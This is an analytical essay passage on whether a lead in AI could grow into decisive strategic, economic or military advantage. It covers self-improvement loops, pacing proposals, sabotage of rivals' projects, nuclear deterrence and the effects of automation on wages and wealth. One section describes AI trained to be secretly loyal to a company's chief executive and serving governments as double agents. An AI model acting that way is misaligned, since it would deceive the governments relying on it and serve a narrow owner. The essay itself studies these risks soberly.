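Other factors limit a lead by helping followers catch up. Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of training methods with them. Anyone who steals the trained parameters of a model that does AI research can use it for the same work, but needs chips to run it. Rivals can also imitate a model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. Microsoft AI (2026) describes capabilities acquired this way as faster to obtain but less steerable, and trained its own model from scratch instead. Openness about safety can also inform competitors. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text would give competitors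 "a clearer picture of where we stand".

Rivals can limit a leader's advantage by copying its models, but this works best on models that outsiders can query, and Cotra thinks a leader might keep its most advanced AI to itself. She would require companies to sell access to any model they use internally. Copying also takes time. If a rival needs three months to copy a model, the copy is still quite useful when capability doubles once a year, but not very useful when it doubles every few weeks.

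Finally, rivals can start feedback loops of their own, or at least find the same way to speed up a little later. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, looked at progress on a broad index of AI capabilities kept by the research group Epoch AI. The best models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. At first only OpenAI sped up, which gave it a dominant lead for something like a year. In late 2025, Anthropic's models also began to improve about twice as fast, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

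### Where the leads stood in late 2026

The ranking of the top AI companies kept changing. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) that this Google model had taken first place on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and the next day it ranked Google's newly released Gemini 4 Neon third. Epoch AI lists Google as the record holder in March 2025, OpenAI in April, Google in November and OpenAI again in December. These changes suggest that no company's lead is reinforcing itself yet, at least among models that companies have shown to outsiders.

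Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were also fairly close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open one. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier. Other flagship open-weight releases since 2024 had mostly been two to six months behind at launch. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and has more recently been about two to three and a half months.

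How far open models lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of over half a year in cybersecurity. The harder tests are probably a better guide to what a model could do for a laboratory or an army, so the smallest figures probably understate the lag.

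A constant lag in months can also hide a growing gap in capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models reach a given length of task about 4.4 months after closed ones. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months, so the lag is worth a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. If closed models improved twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, it would be worth a factor of 3. Mozilla's figures don't point that way, however: open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, so they are gaining. (Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it drew on METR's data for this.)

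China appears to be much closer to the United States in models than in computing capacity. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo. Yet Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but Chinese developers have evidently stayed within months of the frontier with much less compute at their biggest sites, perhaps partly by imitation. Keeping up would be harder if AI did the research, because the number of AI researchers a country can run depends on its chips. Of the evidence on leads, the difference in compute is the best reason to expect the gap to widen.

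### Evidence from inside the companies

All of these rankings leave out models that companies keep private. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and nobody outside can say how much earlier. A company might also get more out of a model it has already released. James Tillman argues in Forethought's *ForeWord* (November 2026) that some recent models keep improving when they get far more compute for one task than they had for any task in training. A company with spare chips could use a huge amount of compute on a single problem, such as finding a more efficient training algorithm. Rivals with an equally good model might not be able to afford to do the same.

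AI is doing a growing share of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The rise is fast, but 26% is still far from AI doing the research without people. If Claude did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would be finished only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74).

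AI may help people work faster. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, from which Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, infers that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Two sets of self-reports collected by METR (2026) gave gains of around two and four times, both with strong warnings about their reliability. Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he found that the tasks AI completed reliably in real work were 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of such tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

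The best candidate for an acceleration already under way is OpenAI's pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, tested on the company's own code, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

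A self-improving loop could produce such a bend, but so could other things. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more ordinary explanation that fits the dates well, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. If so, the fast decline came partly from delayed gains and shouldn't last.

Faster falls in loss also don't always bring matching gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Two broad capability indices show no acceleration to match the one in loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative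 explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), did find strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which every leading company now has.

Progress has sped up and AI is contributing more to it, but no company had visibly pulled away by the end of 2026. Faster progress doesn't create a leader if every company shares in it, but it does make any existing lead more valuable once AI can do AI research without human help. As the table above shows, a lead that stays the same size in the early years is only weak evidence that it will stay that size later.

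### What a 60 to 90 day wait would do

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow the loop down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this wait as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The wait is meant to improve safety, but it would also affect developers' leads.

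If the two companies in the worked example both had to wait 90 days between generations of models, neither could complete a generation more than once every three months, however fast research became. The leader would still reach each generation three months before its rival, but it could never be more than one generation ahead. With a 60-day wait, it could be at most two ahead. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, the leader's model would be at most twice as capable as its rival's with the 90-day wait, and at most four times as capable with the 60-day wait. Without a wait, the lead would have reached a factor of 15 and kept growing.

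These caps depend on what counts as "much stronger". If each generation were ten times as capable as the last, the same lead could mean a 10-fold or even 100-fold advantage in capability. A developer might also try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, unless the law required each new model to be compared with the last one that had completed the waiting period.

The wait would help followers more if they could use it to catch up. During the 90 days, rivals could imitate the leader's new model (if they can query it) or hire the people who built it. But the leader could also use the time to find better training methods, then release the stored-up improvements all at once when the wait ended. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a different proposal, from Pachocki, under which companies would stop at common limits on pretraining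 loss and other measures until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that companies held at such a limit would spend the time finding better training methods and would also get more out of reinforcement learning.

Pachocki's common limits would do more to close a gap between companies than Amodei's wait. If the leader has to stop at a limit, the others can catch up, although the first company to learn to monitor its models well enough may then go on alone. A fixed wait delays each company but keeps them in the same order. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's September essay on the grounds that his company was winning the race it proposed to slow. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but a wait that bound everyone would hold back the leader the most, since its feedback loop would be the first to run away.

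A wait that bound only some companies could let the others narrow the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag is almost exactly as long as the longest wait Amodei suggests, so a Chinese developer exempt from an American law might close most of its gap during a single wait. It would close less if the leading American company kept improving its models by other means, or if that company's unreleased models were further ahead than its public ones. If the gap did narrow, power would be less concentrated among countries, but the country that had agreed to wait would have good reason to stop waiting.

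The wait would also restrict only one use of the stronger model. During those two or three months, its owner could still sell it, or use it to design weapons or trade stocks.

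## What would turn a lead into decisive advantage

A company whose AI is 15 times as capable as its nearest rival's still has no army, few factories and no right to tax anyone. To dominate other people, it would have to turn its lead into something they couldn't resist, and so would a country.

### Having an advantage and using it

A lead becomes what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage when an actor's technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Tom Davidson, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought, 2025).

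An actor that used such an advantage successfully could form a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can stop any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls things like taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic as well as a world dictatorship, and he thought a good singleton could end arms races. But if a singleton goes bad, there is no other country to overtake it, take in its refugees or set a better example.

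An actor with a decisive advantage may choose not to use it. The United States didn't conquer the world when it alone had nuclear weapons. Bostrom therefore keeps the advantage separate from the willingness to use it, whereas *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* makes "plausible political will" part of the definition. Its example is a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity, which a terrorist group might use but a democracy wouldn't. Including political will is reasonable for judging weapons, but Bostrom's version is better for judging power, because a president who shows restraint may be succeeded by one who doesn't, and the successor would inherit the same advantage.

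The argument that a lead in AI would end in domination has four premises:

1. One actor gains a large lead in AI.
2. It can convert this lead into power in the outside world.
3. Its rivals can't block the conversion.
4. It acts on the advantage that results.

Accelerating AI research might give one actor the lead. If that actor gained a decisive advantage but did not use it to dominate others, everyone else would still depend on its restraint.

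### How capability could become power

The most obvious route is military. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a thousandfold increase in research effort would produce more than a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, if thinking were all that research required. To allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, it raises the required increase to ten thousandfold, which it still expects AI to exceed easily. A country could direct much of that research at weapons. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), suggests that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. However, the coalition had already built its aircraft and trained their crews, while a leader in AI would still have to build the weapons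 it designed.

Cyberattacks are quicker because they need no new factories. When Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, it judged the model too dangerous for general release and let selected companies, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, use it to find flaws in their own software. The precaution was probably sensible, but it meant one company decided who could protect themselves first.

AI might also help its owner plan better than others and persuade them to cooperate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that in one well-known set of persuasion tests, the most a subject stood to lose was a bonus of about £20, which would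 go to charity. A general asked to join a coup would have far more to lose, so the results may not carry over to that case.

The remaining route is economic growth. It is the most relevant to power concentration without hostile intent because, as Davidson notes, a country could take it without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

Suppose that a country with 25% of world output uses AI to grow by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. After *t* years, its share of world output is:

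share = (0.25 × 1.30ᵗ) / (0.25 × 1.30ᵗ + 0.75 × 1.03ᵗ)

The country passes half of world output in under five years, 90% after about 14, and 99% after about 25. By then the other countries produce twice as much as they did at the start, so their people may well be better off. But the leader produces about 700 times as much as it did, and could outspend all the others combined on anything it cared about.

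The result depends on how far the other countries lag behind, as the following figures show.

| Annual growth elsewhere | Years until the leader has 50% | Years until 90% | Years until 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.7 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| 15% | 9.0 | 26.9 | 46.4 |
| 25% | 28.0 | 84.0 | 145.2 |

If world output grew 30% a year, it would double in less than three years, whereas recently it has doubled about every 30. Davidson expects something like this because he thinks that once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output to build still more. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

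The example also assumes that the leader grows faster than everyone else. In Davidson's main argument, it needs only to start out larger. He uses this equation for an economy that starts with output Y₀:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here *k* is the same constant for every country. The equation implies that an economy's growth rate is *k* times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

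Take two countries that don't trade or share technology. A is twice the size of B, and at first A grows at 4% a year and B at 2%. After 10 years, A is 2.7 times as large as B. After 20 years it is 6 times as large, and after 24 years 26 times. With ordinary exponential growth at a common rate, A would have stayed twice as large forever. (In year 25 the equation makes A's output infinite, so it can't hold for that long. It describes only the period before land, energy or something else runs short.)

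### Trade and copying

Once countries trade, they no longer grow as separate units. If a country with 25% of world output refused to trade and the rest of the world formed a single bloc, the bloc would be three times as large and grow three times as fast. By this argument, a country can outgrow the rest of the world only if it already has more than half of world output.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the United States, which now has about 25%, multiplied its output eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be a little over 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. A temporary lead might also be enough. In the 30% example, if other countries matched the leader's growth rate after five years, the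 leader would have about 52% of world output by then, and would keep that share if everyone went on growing at 30%. But if growth rates began to rise with the size of an economy, 52% would be just enough for the leader to pull away.

No country makes everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover fairly soon. Just threatening to end trade might win it favourable terms. Davidson thinks such a country would more likely withdraw from trade gradually.

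Copying by other countries is a much harder problem for the leader, and Davidson finds this objection fairly convincing. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technologies that others had invented. Something similar would probably happen with advanced AI, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. For example, an American company would earn a lot by having its AI show German workers how to build robots in their existing factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for the work, the Germans might keep most of the gains.

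If American companies bought German factories, the output would still count as German, though the profits would go to Americans. But the German government could tax or even seize the factories, so owning factories abroad gives less power than owning them at home.

To stop the copying, the leader's government would have to forbid its own companies to make profitable sales, keep out spies, and prevent anyone abroad from reverse-engineering a robot. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to keep technology from spreading. The growth route is therefore less innocent than it first appears, because ordinary commerce would tend to undo the lead. Yet the people making that effort might mean well. The case Davidson considers most likely is a group of democracies extending today's export controls on AI chips to stay ahead of authoritarian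 countries.

Members of such a group would have some reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop a group with a strong shared ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a breakaway.

A leading country would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and other countries would then catch up. Its lead might become permanent if it used that lead to claim resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the energy available in space would keep its position after losing its technological lead. Other countries, some of them with nuclear weapons, would see this coming and might try to stop it.

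### Nuclear deterrence

A nuclear power deters attack because it can retaliate even after a surprise strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when this works. An attacker gains a prize V if its first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, which happens with probability π. Otherwise it suffers retaliation that costs D. The attack itself costs I in either case. Attacking pays only if the prize is greater than:

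V\* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose an attacker loses 1 unit by launching a first strike and another 100 to retaliation if the strike fails. If the strike has a 10% chance of success, the prize must be worth 910 units to justify it. That falls to 102 at a 50% chance, about 12 at 90%, and about 2 at 99%. AI could therefore weaken deterrence by raising the chance of a successful first strike, even without making nuclear weapons obsolete. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI might make missiles and submarines easier to find, and how autonomous weapons might disable the systems that command them.

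The defender may be slow to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the newest class of American missile submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and is due to end in 2031, and the class is expected to serve until late in the century. An adversary whose AI found a weakness in the design could exploit it long before anyone built a replacement.

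Still, Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think countries behind in AI could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. The leader would also have to trust its estimate of π for a strike it could never rehearse. If its planners believed the chance of success was 99% and it was really 90%, they would have underestimated the risk of retaliation tenfold. Deterrence probably rules out open conquest of a nuclear power for some time after AI overtakes people at research.

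Nuclear threats can credibly deter an invasion, but they are much less useful against a rival's economic growth, because a threat to start a nuclear war over another country's growth rate is mostly not believable. This could change if governments came to think their survival was at stake. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that they might then accept a risk of nuclear war to keep a rival from acquiring powerful AI.

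### Sabotage

A less drastic option is to damage the rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could start with cyberattacks on the data centres and, if those failed, might bomb them. If every state knew this, none would try to race ahead, and the leaders might agree to develop AI more slowly.

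Wildeford and Delaney object that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several respects. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and nobody has said how much improvement is too much. A government may not know what its rival has built. Sabotage might also fail, because engineers can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. And the threat of sabotage may not be believable, because in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could lose far more than it gained by attacking an American AI project.

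The difficulty of seeing what a rival has done is probably the most serious of these. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that after the first Soviet nuclear test, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the result. AI development leaves no similar physical evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. One government might attack a project that posed no threat, while another might not act until it was too late.

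Defenders of MAIM answered some of these points in replies beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article. They proposed drawing a fairly clear line at using thousands of AI systems for fully automated AI research. They expected such an effort to take months and need a large concentration of chips, so rivals would have time to notice and disrupt it. They also described stealing a model's trained parameters as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap without destroying anything. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

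Sabotage that delays a project by three months is enough to erase a three-month lead. A rival that acted early could therefore do a lot with modest means, if it knew where to strike and was willing to risk the response. Sabotage would have less effect once the leader had turned its advantage into factories and weapons.

### Factories and slow adoption

Building those factories takes time. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that a new weapon may need large amounts of power and long physical tests, that armed forces have to fit it in with what they already use, and that it may not work in the field. AI could shorten some of this by running simulations and choosing experiments well. Eventually robots could build more robots, but people would have to build the first ones. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI arrives, the stock of machines and buildings would take about a year to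 double, which is very fast by historical standards but slow enough for rivals to notice.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader objection. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change its surroundings, and argue that this power grows slowly because people and organisations have to adapt. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around it. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now old, but the gap between trying a tool and relying on it remains. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades.

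Faster AI research doesn't answer this objection. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better algorithm doesn't make a hospital regulator work faster. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that advanced AI would spread quickly.

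Slow adoption would delay a leader that needed the whole economy to change. It matters less to a leader that can use AI within its own organisation, as AI companies already do in their research. It can even help the leader, because other countries' companies would also adopt AI slowly, and the growth argument depends on how far they lag. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret. Their objection is therefore strongest against a sudden economic takeover and doesn't address a military one.

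### Could a company outmatch a state?

The points so far fit a country best, because it already has an army and a tax system. Cotra argued in June 2026 that a company might gain a similar advantage. If a short lead grew into a very large one, other institutions could defend themselves against the leading company's AI (Claude, in her example) only by using that same AI.

She describes two ways this could go wrong. If the company sold its AI to the police and the army but had trained it to be loyal to the chief executive, the government would in effect be run by foreign double agents. If the company kept its best AI to itself, it might develop weapons that threatened the American armed forces. Her remedies include requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to change this secretly,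 and an outside body would have to check compliance.

Davidson worked out what it would take for a company to gain a decisive advantage through growth alone. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Suppose the company acquired $1 trillion of machines and had nine months before its rivals caught up. It would finish with $512 trillion if the machines doubled every month, but only about $1.7 trillion if they doubled every year. Davidson thought it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a company would win this way. He later raised his estimate, reasoning that a company that had just gone through a software intelligence explosion would have AI much better than the first AGI.

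The usual reply is that the company's government would act first. In the discussion of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that an economically dominant company was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking everyone else's. Data centres are large buildings that draw power from a public grid, and police can enter them. Davidson points out that a government would also have strong national security reasons to step in, because industrial strength on that scale can become military strength.

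This reply is convincing if the government notices in time and can still manage without the company. Cotra's scenario is dangerous because the interval might be short. Davidson expects a company in that position to lobby hard, fight in court and try to make the government depend on its services, as the ministries in the invented country came to depend on their supplier. A minister may decide not to discipline a company if doing so would mean switching off the tax office.

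Government action might not spread power either. A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch could then decide when to release models and what values to train into them. This would remove the threat from the company's chief executive, but the president would command the company's AI as well as the army.

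## What full automation would do to wages and wealth

A country could outgrow all its rivals while most of its people receive little of what it produces. Most people live mainly on wages, while a much smaller number live on what they own. Both kinds of income have grown over the last two centuries, but under full automation, in which machines can do every job, income from ownership could keep growing while wages do not.

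### Why more machines have meant higher pay

Economists use "capital" to mean everything productive apart from labour, such as a barber's chair and scissors. Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the rich save more than others and earn better returns, so wealth concentrates until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have depended on each other. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. As hammers accumulate, each one earns its owner less, and the labour of people who can use them becomes more valuable.

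Their other example is a desert in which a few people own all the oases. Each owner gains by digging another oasis. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls faster than the quantity rises, so the owners earn less than they did before, while everyone else has plenty of water.

Whether owners or workers gain from new capital depends on how easily machines replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives the example of wages rising 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. A common way to describe an economy in which σ stays constant is:

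Y = A × [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers, A is the general level of technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital in production. If each machine and each worker earns what the last one adds to output, then capital's share of income is:

capital share = αk^ρ / (αk^ρ + 1 − α)

k is capital per worker, K/L, and the labour share is 1 minus the capital share. If σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the capital share stays at α however much capital there is. In the table, α is one third and k starts at 1.

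| Capital per worker | Capital share if σ = 0.5 | Wage if σ = 0.5 | Capital share if σ = 2 | Wage if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1.0 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5% | 2.0 | 61% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 2.2 | 83% | 4.0 |

When σ is 0.5, the owners have ten times as many machines in the second row but earn about 80% less, like the owners of the oases. When σ is 2, their income grows more than fivefold.

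Workers' pay rises in both cases, even when labour's share falls. In the last row, pay quadruples when σ is 2, although labour's share has fallen to 17%. When σ is 0.5, pay only slightly more than doubles.

### When wages fall

More capital always raises wages in that formula because the technology stays the same. Wages can fall only if machines become able to do new kinds of work faster than people build more machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

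They divide all work into small tasks, of which machines can do a share Φ (phi) and people can do all. Production needs every kind of task, so σ, which now measures how easily one task replaces another, is below one. As long as labour is scarce, output is:

Y = A × [K^ρ × Φ^(1/σ) + L^ρ × (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)]^(1/ρ)

Suppose that there are ten machines for every worker, that a machine is as good as a person at any task it can do, and that σ is 0.5.

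| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| All | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation helps workers at first, because they can concentrate on the tasks that limit output. Beyond about 70% automation, too many workers compete for too few of those tasks. At about 91%, some have to take jobs that machines also do, and a person's work then pays only as much as a machine's.

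Building more machines can keep wages up for a while. With 100 machines per worker instead of ten, the wage at 90% automation would be about 30 instead of 1.2. But if machines can do everything, the wage is 1 no matter how many machines there are.

Korinek and Suh also simulated several futures. Whether full automation took 20 years or only five, the economy would grow about ten times as fast as usual, but wages would collapse before automation was complete. If AI automated many jobs quickly and then left a long tail of difficult ones, wages would collapse and later recover as capital accumulated. A shortage of resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, would leave workers worse off, while automating research would raise everyone's income. Slowing automation could also raise wages considerably, but the economy would lose a growing amount of output.

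Some workers could lose well before full automation. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, distinguish workers by how AI affects their jobs. Customer service agents and routine coders compete with AI directly, so their pay falls as AI gets cheaper, even while total output rises. Doctors' and teachers' pay keeps pace with output, and the pay of engineers who build AI rises faster. A company with a monopoly on AI would charge more and sell less, which would displace fewer workers but leave less output to share.

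### Pay after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what people would earn if AI could do any job, given enough compute, and the supply of compute kept growing. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which people value but growth doesn't require. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Output then approaches a sum:

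output = A × (total compute + compute that people's work saves) + the value of supplementary work left to people

A is now the output produced by one unit of compute. Before AGI, workers and machines made each other more productive, but afterwards total output is just the sum of what each contributes.

Suppose an AI system could do an hour of a translator's work with compute that could otherwise produce $40 of output. The translator would earn $40 an hour. If the world's compute then doubled, the economy would roughly double too, but she would still earn $40. A potter doing supplementary work would be no better off, because if his pay rose above the cost of the compute that could replace him, someone would automate his work.

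Labour's share of income can't exceed people's share of the world's total computing ability, counting brains as well as chips. If computers could do 99 times as much as all human brains, labour would get at most 1% of income. Restrepo nonetheless finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI, though some workers could still lose. An improvement that halved the compute needed for translation alone would roughly halve a translator's pay, unless she could do other work.

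His conclusion is probably closer to Korinek and Suh's than it looks. In the table above, the wage after full automation is the same as it was before any automation. The worker loses the much higher pay of the period in between.

Two papers object that some human work would remain essential. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a version of the model includes an essential physical task that no machine can do. If physical work has a weight of 30% in production, workers keep 30% of income however much compute there is. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the remaining bottleneck is people checking what AI systems have done. Both papers dispute Restrepo's premise that compute can eventually replace all human work, but not his reasoning from it. Their objections could hold for decades, but it's harder to see why they should hold forever.

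### Who would own nearly everything

If nearly all income comes from capital, income becomes as unequal as ownership. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in housing, and ordinary houses don't help build robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

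It would settle there only if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Suppose capital earns 30% a year, wages are negligible, and all families start equally rich, but one family in a hundred reinvests 90% of its income while the others reinvest 80%. The thrifty families' wealth then grows by 27% a year and the others' by 24%. After a century, each thrifty family is 11 times as rich as each of the others, and the thrifty 1% own 10% of all wealth. Their share reaches 55% after two centuries and 93% after three.

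A family with a thousandth of a thrifty family's wealth would need almost 300 years to catch up, even if it reinvested every penny and had nothing left to live on. Today, someone without capital can save from wages or found a company. Trammell and Patel expect both options to disappear, since AI would do the work and found the companies.

They conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to the most patient of the people who were richest at the transition, or of their heirs. These owners would also have to invest boldly enough to keep their wealth growing without going bankrupt, and stop their descendants from spending it, perhaps through family trusts.

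Returns of 30% couldn't last for three centuries on a finite planet. If capital earned 10%, the thrifty family would be only 2.5 times as rich as the others after a century. So the longer very fast growth lasts, the more patience alone concentrates wealth, but the advantage of starting rich doesn't depend on how long that growth lasts.

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import equipment for their underused workers to operate. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that this advantage disappears when capital can easily replace labour. Trammell and Patel infer that each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to its initial capital per person.

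In the long run, the owners of chips and robots might gain more than the companies that make AI models. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) notes that software can spread almost instantly to all available hardware. It expects chips and robots to become the scarce input, so software's share of income might soar at first and then shrink towards zero, leaving hardware owners with nearly all income.

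### Would people keep paying for people?

A concert by human musicians isn't quite the same product as an identical performance by robots. Trammell examines this objection to his own argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose people's satisfaction is:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

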